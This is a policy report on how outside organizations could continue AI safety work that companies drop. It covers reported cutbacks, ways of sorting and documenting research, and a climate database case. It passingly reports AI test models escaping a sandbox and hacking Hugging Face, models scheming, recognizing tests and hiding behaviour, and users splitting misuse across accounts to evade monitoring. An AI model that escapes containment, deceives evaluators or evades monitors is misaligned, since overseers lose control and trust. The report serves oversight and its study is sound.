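# Preparing independent organizations to take over AI safety work that companies drop

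## Safety work inside AI companies and the record of cutbacks

Much of the technical work on making advanced AI safe happens inside the companies that build it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all train very large models and employ people to find out what those models could do wrong and prevent it. Doing the work there makes sense because these employees see a new model before anyone else does and have the computing power to study it. But the company pays for the work, picks the people and decides what they may publish, so it can shrink or redirect the work whenever its priorities change.

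Nonprofits, university groups and government institutes work on the same problems from outside the companies, though their field is smaller. The practical question is whether any of them could continue safety work that a company drops, and what they would need to arrange beforehand.

In this report, a *pullback* is a company's cut, reassignment, closure or withholding of safety work it used to do, whether or not the company announces it. The definition deliberately includes a team whose members all keep their jobs but now work on product launches, and a group that continues its research but stops publishing. A resignation counts only if the company leaves the post empty. *Surge capacity* is the ability to raise output quickly above the normal level when a need appears. It usually comes from *slack*, which is capacity that somebody pays for but doesn't fully use for its main purpose in ordinary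 times. For example, an evaluation group with two engineers who spend quiet months improving its tools can move them onto an abandoned project next week, while even a very good group can't do this if everyone is booked until spring.

### What the teams do

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, rather than a similar goal that happened to score well in training. Much of their work is on the training signal. With rule-based rewards, for instance, developers write rules for what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, a second model grades answers against those rules, and training pushes the first model towards higher grades.

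Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between question and answer. They look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or a plan, then alter those patterns to check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In related work, researchers read the model's "chain-of-thought", the written reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes researchers who consider this readable reasoning a lucky accident and worry that new model designs will lose it.

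Dangerous-capability evaluations estimate how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or how much AI research it could do by itself. Testers set tasks, give the model tools and time, and often use a "helpful-only" variant that has had little or no training to refuse. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

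The safeguards against harmful use of a capable model are trained refusals, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and monitoring of customer accounts. Monitoring is difficult because a user can break a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, reports that academics demonstrated this technique and that it later appeared in real misuse.

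Incident response starts once something has gone wrong. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After an event like that, somebody has to work out from the logs what the models did, close the route they used, and decide which other tests to pause.

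These jobs overlap, so a single departure or reorganization can affect several kinds of work. Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems from 2024 to 2026, was responsible for alignment, rule-based rewards and capability evaluations.

### The inside and outside fields compared

The best recent count of people doing safety work outside the companies covers only one of these jobs, third-party evaluation, which means tests and reviews by organizations other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people work full-time on such evaluations of frontier AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Several of the paper's contributors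 work in this field and want it to grow, so a low count supports their argument, but the estimate draws on public information and the order of magnitude seems right.

The American government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Anyone who plans to rely on a government institute as the fallback should probably allow for the possibility of it cutting back too.

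Counts of safety staff inside AI companies are mostly guesswork. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki, repeats a 2025 estimate that the whole AI safety field has about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The underlying tally places only around 90 of the technical people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, which is almost certainly too low. It lists fifteen people at OpenAI and relies largely on organizations' websites, and a researcher at one of the listed groups called the figure for his own group a major undercount.

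The qualitative evidence is better, and it suggests the opposite. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators generally have a fraction of developers' computing budget, personnel and specialized tools, and rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, sometimes only days, before they must deliver results. So even if both sides had similar numbers of people, which nobody has shown, the outsiders would get less done per person on anything that needs a frontier model.

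Money is lopsided as well. The same wiki puts total philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, but this is a rough figure from a secondary source and is two years out of date. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, or around $110 million a day, so a year of philanthropic funding for the field is about equal to one day of OpenAI's revenue. A budget decision in one company could therefore easily outweigh everything donors could do in response, although revenue doesn't measure how much OpenAI spends on safety.

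Organizations outside the companies also have little spare capacity. If every frontier developer asked for audits at the highest level that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, existing organizations couldn't meet the demand. They already choose which systems to examine based on the expected risk and what they could learn.

### The record since 2024

OpenAI accounts for most of the known cases. Some of that is probably because reporters watch it closely and its former employees talk.

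The first cutback, at OpenAI, is still the clearest. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, had already said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power.

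In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a group that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Its head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. He now works at AVERI, an organization that promotes independent audits, and is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the expertise moved outside the company because one person decided to start an organization. No outside body had planned for it.

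In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. It moved the team's six or seven members to other work, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". By August he had left the company, according to a Financial Times report summarized by ETV Bharat. The team was small for a company of thousands, but it was between a third and a half the size of Apollo Research's entire staff.

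*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a single week in February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it will have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a real argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The change also didn't end any safety work at Anthropic, so it falls outside the definition of a pullback. But it makes a later pullback easier, because Anthropic has removed its own commitment to pause if its safety work falls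 behind.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under the same leader as research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which follows a report in Wired, says the teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, a post that did not exist before. Heidecke, the head of safety, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

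The hardest case to judge came a few weeks later. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dent (2026) covered the same report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI flatly denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed, and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its story.

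The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior people in separate groups handle separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether what remains is still a team.

In June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that built automated attacks to expose weaknesses in AI systems and filters to block harmful behaviour while the systems run. About four months later it let them go. Gold (2026) first reported the split in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, which included a spokesperson's comment that the arrangement hadn't worked out as planned. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Meta attributed the split to differences in working style and said it remained committed to safety and alignment work. Before June, Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards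 agency NIST. Meta therefore hired away the team of a working independent supplier and then dropped it, which is arguably worse than an ordinary team closure for anyone counting on outside capacity. It isn't clear how much of the start-up's earlier business the founders can return to.

Google and xAI are harder to assess, partly because outsiders see less of their work. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing of its models without naming the testers, and Brundage and colleagues describe xAI's and Meta's use of external assessment as variable. A pullback at a company that discloses little could go unnoticed for a long time, so a list built from news reports will over-represent companies that disclose more or have more leaks.

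### Integrated or ended

OpenAI has tended to answer these stories by saying that the work continues, closer to the people who build the models. It said this about Superalignment in 2024 and gave a similar reply about Preparedness.

This could be true, and it could even be an improvement. A separate safety team often meets a model late, when the training run is over and the model is hard to change. A safety researcher who sits with the training team can change the data or the reward early enough to affect the model. But a separate team has its own budget, a manager whose job doesn't depend on the launch date, and somebody who looks at all the risks together. Constantin makes this last point about Preparedness, and losing that overview is the most worrying part of the change if the report is right. A model might be fairly good at hacking and fairly good at running its own research, and two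 separate owners could each pass it without anyone checking what it could do with both skills.

The organization chart can't settle this. A handful of other facts mostly could:

- how much computing power the safety work gets, compared with before;
- how many people spend most of their week on it, whatever their job titles;
- who can delay a release on safety grounds, and whether they ever have;
- whether the company still runs the same tests to the same depth, and publishes the results with each new model.

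A company that merges its safety team with another has integrated the work if, a year later, the tests are as thorough as before, safety work has kept its share of computing, and a named person can still stop a launch. If the published evaluations become less detailed and nobody can say whose approval a launch needs, the work has probably shrunk. Less detailed reports might only mean more secrecy, but withholding results also counts as a pullback because outsiders lose access to them.

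Almost none of this is visible from outside. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see records of computing allocation and governance and interview staff, which is about the right list. They know of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and they cite analyses that found the quality of public reporting on evaluations falling. They also observe that companies have mostly not made claims specific enough for outsiders to verify. Superalignment is an exception. OpenAI had promised the team a percentage of its computing power, so when people said the team never got it, there was a specific commitment to check against.

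The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI did cut back its work on Superalignment. It also closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, though it is unknown how much of their work continues elsewhere in the company. The July merger and the Preparedness change may or may not be cutbacks. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing figures for staff and computing power from before and after the changes.

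### Signs of growth

The same companies expanded some of their safety work in 2026. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI ran a pilot in which evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside the company. In the same period, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, an account they dispute. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists new work into November, including Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and new protections for teenagers. A list of announcements is weak evidence about staffing or computing power, and protecting teenagers is very different from Superalignment's purpose, but the list suggests that OpenAI hasn't given up on safety.

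OpenAI may well do more safety work in total today than it did in early 2024, despite the closures. The company has grown enormously and its models have become more dangerous, and both are reasons for more evaluation and more safeguards. But growth in the total can hide the loss of a particular line of research, and the teams that closed tended to do long-range or advisory work that no product depended on. With so few cases, this pattern is only a guess. Still, someone preparing an outside organization would do better to ask which kinds of work a company could drop without delaying a launch than to assume a general retreat from safety.

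The new arrangements with outsiders also depend on the companies' continued goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators as a check on their own practices, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what those evaluators see or stop using them.

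## Choosing which abandoned work to take over

Companies seldom announce that they are cutting back on safety work, so an outside organization usually has to infer it from indirect signs. It then has to work out what the company stopped doing and which parts of that work it could take over. An organization that starts by asking what it could take over will probably pick work it already likes, whether or not any company dropped it.

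### Detecting a pullback

One person should keep a dated log for each company that records who holds each safety post, how long outside testers had with each new model, what the safety researchers published, and what each system card (the safety document a company publishes with a model) contained. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell a cut to safety work from ordinary change.

Departures are the easiest sign to see, but they are weak evidence about the work itself. Two researchers' resignations made news in February 2026, and the accounts of them don't describe the end of a programme. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported interest in putting advertising into ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, as Barrett recounts.

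The firings at OpenAI last autumn are a harder case. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Balesni's worry was reasonable, but anyone who had started replacing METR's work in October would have wasted the effort. It is also possible to miss work that has been dropped, because a team can lose its purpose while everyone stays employed. The log should track positions and what the people in them work on.

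Shorter testing periods are better evidence because they concern the work directly. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single connection to the model with a cap on queries, which further limits how much they can test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest periods exceed 20 business days. But a minor update needs less testing than a big jump in capability, and a short window for outsiders doesn't show how long the company's own staff tested. It is therefore fairest to compare similar releases from the same company, recording the query limit as well as the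 number of days.

A section may disappear from a system card because the company stopped running the test, because the test became useless once every new model passed it, or because the results moved to another document. A company can also keep a section for years while its test becomes too easy to reveal anything, which is harder to spot.

Publication counts lag the work by months, so a team's last papers can keep appearing long after it closes. A healthy team may also publish nothing for half a year because it is dealing with an incident. The computing power used for safety work would be the best signal if outsiders could see it. They would need both the amount and its share of the company's total, since the share can fall while the amount rises.

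Announcements of new safety work deserve the same scepticism. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The log should record what testers can actually do, and list the announcement only as a claim to check.

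### Identifying what was lost

A company can lose people, computing power, publication, authority or a whole function, and each loss calls for a different response.

If people leave and the company doesn't replace them, an outside group can try to hire them and may recover much of the lost knowledge. If a team keeps its people but loses computing power, as reportedly happened to Superalignment, outsiders can't replace it, but they could take on the work that needs little computing power and leave the team's remaining allocation for the rest.

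A company that stops publishing may still be doing the work internally. In that case, outsiders would do better to reproduce the missing results on models they can access than to rebuild the programme. Lost authority is the hardest loss for an outside organization to make up for. If the head of safety could once delay a launch and the successor can't, outside research can't restore that power, although published evidence can make a bad launch more embarrassing for the company.

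Only the loss of a whole function calls for anything like a full takeover. The disputed change to OpenAI's Preparedness team shows why it matters exactly what was lost. If OpenAI lost only the overview across risks, an outside group that built another set of biology tests would have duplicated work the company was still doing. A combined assessment across risks would have come closer to replacing what was lost.

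### Four questions for each piece of work

The next step is to break the lost work into pieces and ask the same four questions about each:

- Does it need unreleased models or training records?
- Does it need authority over a release, or over the model itself?
- Does it involve hazardous information?
- Does it need frontier-scale computing?

A piece of work that needs authority is not movable. Otherwise, a piece that needs unreleased models or records is movable only with company access. Everything else is movable now if the organization can handle the hazards and pay for the computing. The table gives typical answers, though individual projects will differ.

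| Work | Unreleased models or records | Authority | Hazardous information | Frontier-scale computing | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | No | No | Rarely | No | Movable now |
| Evaluation science (how well tests measure what they claim to) | No | No | Sometimes | No | Movable now |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | No | No | Rarely | No | Movable now |
| Pre-release testing | Yes | No | Often | Sometimes | Only with access |
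| Review of training runs | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only with access |
| Safety training of the production model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Not movable |
| Release decisions | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Not movable |

One team's work can fall into all three classes. For example, outsiders can design a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but they need access to run it on an unreleased model, and only the company can decide that the result should stop the launch. Sorting the work by team instead of by task would hide these differences.

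Training-run reviews show why access matters so much. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly concerned with scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model might show such a tendency halfway through training and have learned to hide it by the end, in which case a test of the finished model would find nothing. Apollo proposes three kinds of review:

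- In checkpoint evaluations, the reviewer tests copies of the model saved during training.
- In data inspections, the reviewer examines the example answers, practice tasks and rewards that shaped the model, along with records of its attempts.
- In process reviews, the developer hands over a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

Process reviews address a problem that the training data alone might not reveal. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning in a half-trained model and adds examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty such fixes, the developer may only have trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can't tell whether this happened.

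Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to offer these reviews. It also concedes that developers know far more about their training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement. So even with access, outsiders probably can't reproduce everything an internal review team did.

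Outsiders and developers can share the work of evaluating checkpoints. In Apollo's simplest version, outsiders write a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and sends back the model's responses. An outside group could write those tests now, before any company agrees to run them.

Hazardous information can complicate work that needs no permission from a company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A group that repeats such a study has to store the attacks safely and decide whom to tell. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where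 the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Outsiders are occasionally better placed to do the work. The Forum notes that they may be especially helpful in classified areas where a company lacks the data or expertise. A government institute with cleared staff might then be better suited to the work than the company was or a nonprofit would be.

### How far open-weight models can stand in

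Much of the work that independent organizations can take over now relies on open-weight models, so its value depends on how closely those models resemble the closed models that companies sell. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

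A four-month lag is close enough for a lot of research. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the top open models qualify. Open weights also let researchers read a model's internal activity and retrain it freely. Most outside evaluators of closed models can't do either.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI found in September that open models trailed by about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October that they trailed by 6–7 months in hacking ability. Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of models trained on their questions.

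The research also takes time. If a six-month study uses the best open model available at its start throughout, its results will describe a model roughly ten months behind the frontier. For hacking, the lag would be 12 to 13 months. A team can reduce the lag by repeating its main experiments on a newer model before publishing.

Measuring the lag in months can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time since a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, so it doesn't show how soon an open model will reach 60. The companies' unreleased models are presumably even further ahead.

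Results on an open model may not carry over to closed ones, and the most worrying case is probably behaviour that appears only above some level of capability. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that an older Claude model showed signs of recognizing a test 1–2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for an experimental model. When researchers suppressed that awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. So a test that works on an open model that is worse at recognizing tests could give falsely reassuring results on a closed one. These figures are a year old and compare closed models with each other, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure how often open-model results fail to carry over.

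Results can also fail to carry over when they depend on how a company trained its model. Researchers can show that a certain kind of reward teaches an open model to cheat, but they need the company's training records to find out whether it used that kind of reward. Results that depend on filters or account monitoring may also not carry over, because these aren't part of the downloaded weights. An interpretability method may transfer to another model even when the specific patterns it found in the first model don't exist there.

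As a low-effort check, the team can run the study on two or three open models of different strength. If the effect is stable across them, it is somewhat more likely to hold for a closed model. If it grows, shrinks or reverses as the models get stronger, the team shouldn't extrapolate to closed models, and the work belongs with the projects that need company access.

### An invented example

Suppose a company closes a safety programme with 60 staff. After asking the four questions, an outside organization sorts their work like this:

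| Class | Staff | Share of programme |
|---|---|---|
| Movable now | 15 | 25% |
| Movable only with access | 20 | 33% |
| Not movable | 25 | 42% |

The absorbed share, the fraction of the programme that outsiders can continue, is 15/60 (25%) without access and at most 35/60 (58%) with it.

If restrictions halve what outsiders can get done on the 20 access-dependent jobs, they replace the equivalent of 10 staff, and the absorbed share drops from the maximum to 25/60, or 42%. The 25% that can be absorbed without access could also shrink. If five of those 15 movable jobs turn out to concern behaviour that open models don't show, only 10 remain, or 17%. Outside organizations would also need people to do the movable jobs, and 15 people is roughly the entire staff of Apollo Research.

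The share also measures the amount of labour, not its importance. The 25 people whose work can't move may include the one who could stop a launch, and losing that person might matter more than losing the other 59. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that 58% of the protection survives. The number is still useful for planning, but the later decision about how much spare capacity to pay for starts from the 25%, since access may never be granted.

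### Written triggers

An organization should decide in advance what evidence will make it act. Otherwise the decision will depend on who is most alarmed at the time. The thresholds below are an untested starting point.

| Trigger | Action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | One person asks the company, its outside testers and former staff what changed | Close after 30 days if nothing else turns up |
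| Two different signals within 90 days, at least one about the work itself | Two people identify what was lost, ask the four questions and talk quietly to possible recruits | Decide within three weeks |
| The company confirms the loss, or two people with direct knowledge do so independently | Start the movable work and request access for the rest | Review after 60 days |

The triggers get stricter because false alarms become more harmful. A few unnecessary phone calls take almost no time, but a public takeover of work that the company never dropped wastes months of staff time and may damage relations with the company. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that wrongly accuses a company could lose its existing access.

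Starting late also has drawbacks, because former staff take other jobs and forget details, and the company may release another model before anyone resumes the tests. Some delay is unavoidable because outsiders learn late that work has been dropped. The Financial Times reported the Preparedness change more than two weeks after it was said to have happened.

Let F be the staff-weeks wasted by acting on a false alarm, L the staff-weeks lost by waiting when the pullback is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + L). Suppose waiting would lose 12 staff-weeks. If quiet preparation would waste 4 staff-weeks on a false alarm, it is worth doing once p passes 25%. If a public takeover would waste the equivalent of 36, including the damaged relationship, it is worth doing only once p passes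 75%. These numbers are invented, and damaged trust is hard to express in staff-weeks, but it would be reasonable to start preparing while still thinking that the alarm is probably false.

Past cases give a rough check on the triggers. Superalignment would have met the strictest one as soon as OpenAI disbanded the team. The October firings alone would have prompted only questions. Preparedness falls in between. The departure of the head of safety in July and the reported closure in August would have justified quiet preparation, but after OpenAI's denial, an outside organization should have gone no further without confirmation from people who knew the work. Constantin's article first appeared without a comment from OpenAI, and the denial was added a day later, so waiting one day would have changed the decision.

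## Documenting research so another team can continue it

Staff who take over a dropped project need to know what the previous team was trying to find out and how far it got. They can rarely learn enough about this from published papers. Researchers write papers to present a finished result, so they tend to leave out failed attempts and the experiment they would have run next.

### What strangers need

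A research agenda that another team can resume has seven parts. The table shows them for an invented project in which a team has built a detector that uses an open-weight model's internal activity to flag answers where the model is lying. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The question and why it matters | Does a detector trained on one kind of lie catch other kinds? If it doesn't, a company that relies on it will miss lies. |
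| Results, including failures | It catches 80% of lies about facts but 35% of lies about the model's own plans. Three attempts to train it on longer conversations made no difference. |
| Code and data that run | One command rebuilds the main result from the raw data, with the exact software versions. |
| The next experiments, in order | Try a second model first. If the detector catches under 60% of factual lies there, stop. Otherwise, collect more lies about plans. |
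| Computing needs | 40 chip-hours for one run of the main experiment, 2,000 for the next experiment. |
| Tacit skills | A recording of a researcher separating lies from honest mistakes and explaining the hard cases. |
| A named successor | A researcher at another organization who has read the file and agreed to take over. |

A record of failed attempts may save the new team more time than anything else in the documentation. The new team will probably think of the same obvious ideas, and if the old team spent a month on each of three failed attempts, leaving them out could waste three months. The record should also give the old team's best guess at why each attempt failed, because "made no difference" could mean that the idea was wrong or that the code had a bug.

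The experiments need a ranking and a stopping rule. Without a ranking, a new team given twenty good ideas might spend months on one that the original team was about to abandon.

Tacit skills are the things researchers do well but don't write down, such as noticing early that a training run has gone wrong. Recordings and annotated examples can teach some of these skills. The successor would probably learn more by working alongside the original team for a week, which is a good reason to name the successor while the project is still running. Hiring the original researchers would be even better, but the file should be usable without them.

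### A test of whether the file is good enough

The authors can't judge whether their own file is complete, because they fill its gaps from memory without noticing. A better test is to have two engineers who didn't write the file use it to reproduce one central result within ten working days, with only the computing power it specifies. The engineers should choose the result, because the authors might otherwise document one carefully and neglect the rest. In the first week, the engineers work without the authors' help and write down every question they would have asked. In the second week, the authors answer the questions and the engineers add the answers to the file. The test takes four staff-weeks of the engineers' time. The ten-day limit is an untested starting point.

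The silent first week matters because researchers often can't reproduce a result without help from its authors. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). When he contacted authors with questions, he succeeded with 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. The papers also date from 2017 or earlier, and a team with working code should do better. Still, the authors may well be unreachable after a pullback.

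Chance can also make a reproduction look like a failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed so much that the groups seemed to come from different algorithms. The file should therefore contain the result of every run, and the engineers should agree on what counts as a match before they start the reproduction.

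Suppose the original team ran the main experiment five times, and the detector caught 80% of factual lies on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the engineers run the experiment once, their result should fall within t × s × √(1 + 1/n) of that average, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of original runs, and t is 2.78 for five runs at the usual 95% level. This is about 9 points, so anything from 71% to 89% would count as a match, and a moderate mistake could go unnoticed. If the engineers also do five runs, with a similar spread, the two averages should agree within about 4 points. The four extra runs use 160 chip-hours, which is worthwhile for a much stricter test.

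Even a perfect match doesn't show that the original result was right. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects cases from 17 fields of "leakage", in which a model's test results look too good because it had information during training that it shouldn't have had. Anyone who reruns the same code on the same data will reproduce that error too. After matching the number, the engineers should change something, such as by writing new test questions, and see whether the detector still works. This also gives them some practice at continuing the research, which rerunning someone else's code doesn't.

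### Published agendas that come close

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The project has also published a list of open problems written for newcomers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician can easily find the relevant ones.

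It explains the research question and why it matters well. In its entry on testing models that grade other models' answers, UK AISI explains that people won't be able to evaluate AI systems' work on some high-stakes tasks, and that it is particularly concerned about systems that carry out AI research. Some entries also suggest how to start. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, UK AISI proposes building deliberately misaligned systems and checking whether alignment methods can correct them.

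UK AISI's alignment team also has a good way of finding such questions. The team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. UK AISI expects that researchers can turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields, which outside researchers can work on without knowing the project's history.

The list is less useful for deciding what to do first, though its sections run roughly from theory to experiment, which helps readers find their speciality. UK AISI warns that the amount of detail on a topic mostly reflects where its teams and collaborators have worked, so many of the alignment questions concern debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Computing needs vary by project, and UK AISI decides on support case by case. The Project may pass on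 tacit skills better than a written file could, since it can give researchers an expert to discuss ideas with.

The list is meant to attract people to new projects, so it doesn't name successors or record one team's results and code. Nobody can therefore apply the reproduction test to the list as a whole. The funding is also less durable than the questions, because applications are closed and UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

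Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety research, published a list of 21 research areas with clearer priorities. It marks its favourite topics with a star and those with a high bar for funding with a dagger. Applicants can use these marks to choose a topic, but not to decide which experiment to run first. This list, too, is a call for new proposals, so it doesn't cover half-finished projects or who would take them over.

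*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of interpretability research, is more useful on the shortcomings of current methods. It argues that they need conceptual and practical improvements, and that researchers still have to work out how best to apply them. But it covers a whole field, so a team taking over one project would still need that project's code, computing figures and record of what failed.

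An organization preparing for a pullback can take the questions, and perhaps some of the priorities, from these lists, but it has to get the rest from the team that did the work.

### A database that moved

In climate science, a nonprofit has continued work that a government agency dropped. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, kept a database of American weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. On 8 May 2025, NOAA announced in *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025) that it would make no updates beyond 2024. The nonprofit Climate Central (2025) relaunched the database on 22 October with the full archive since 1980 and new data up to June 2025, so the interruption delayed the figures but left no gap in the record.

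Adam Smith led the project at NOAA for 15 years and now leads it at Climate Central. He left NOAA in April after pressure to stop the work, by his own account in Carrier Management (2025), though NBC News' *Senate Democrats want to revive a NOAA database* (2025) gives the month as May. Climate Central had hired him by August.

It is less clear what continuing the project costs, because coverage of the relaunch doesn't give Climate Central's budget or headcount for it. An unnamed Trump administration official told NBC News that the project had cost NOAA about $300,000 a year and required substantial staff hours. The official was defending the decision to end it, so the figure is unlikely to be an understatement.

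Grist's *Trump killed a crucial disaster database. This nonprofit just saved it* (2025) counts 16 public and private sources for the data. Much of the data was public, but Glasser's *Billion-dollar disaster data returns* (2025) notes that organizations outside government couldn't get some of it. Smith told Glasser that Climate Central had replicated all the sources and partnerships. His years of working with those partners presumably helped, although none of the accounts explains how he did it.

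The method was also known and peer-reviewed, and Climate Central kept it unchanged. In *The rise of billion-dollar US weather and climate disasters* (2026), an episode of S&P Global's podcast All Things Sustainable, Smith describes keeping the same data partners and categories of damage so that the new figures would be comparable with the old. He began extending the database to smaller disasters only later. Other teams should probably also start with the existing method, because if they change it immediately, they can't tell whether a new result reflects a change in the world or in the method.

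It is hard to say how much of the success came from the public archive and method and how much from Smith. Many people asked him how to recreate the database before the relaunch, which suggests that the published material didn't tell them enough. Smith, the project's most experienced scientist, took it over himself, so nobody found out whether strangers could have done it. The case is therefore strong evidence for keeping the same person but fairly weak evidence for the value of good documentation.

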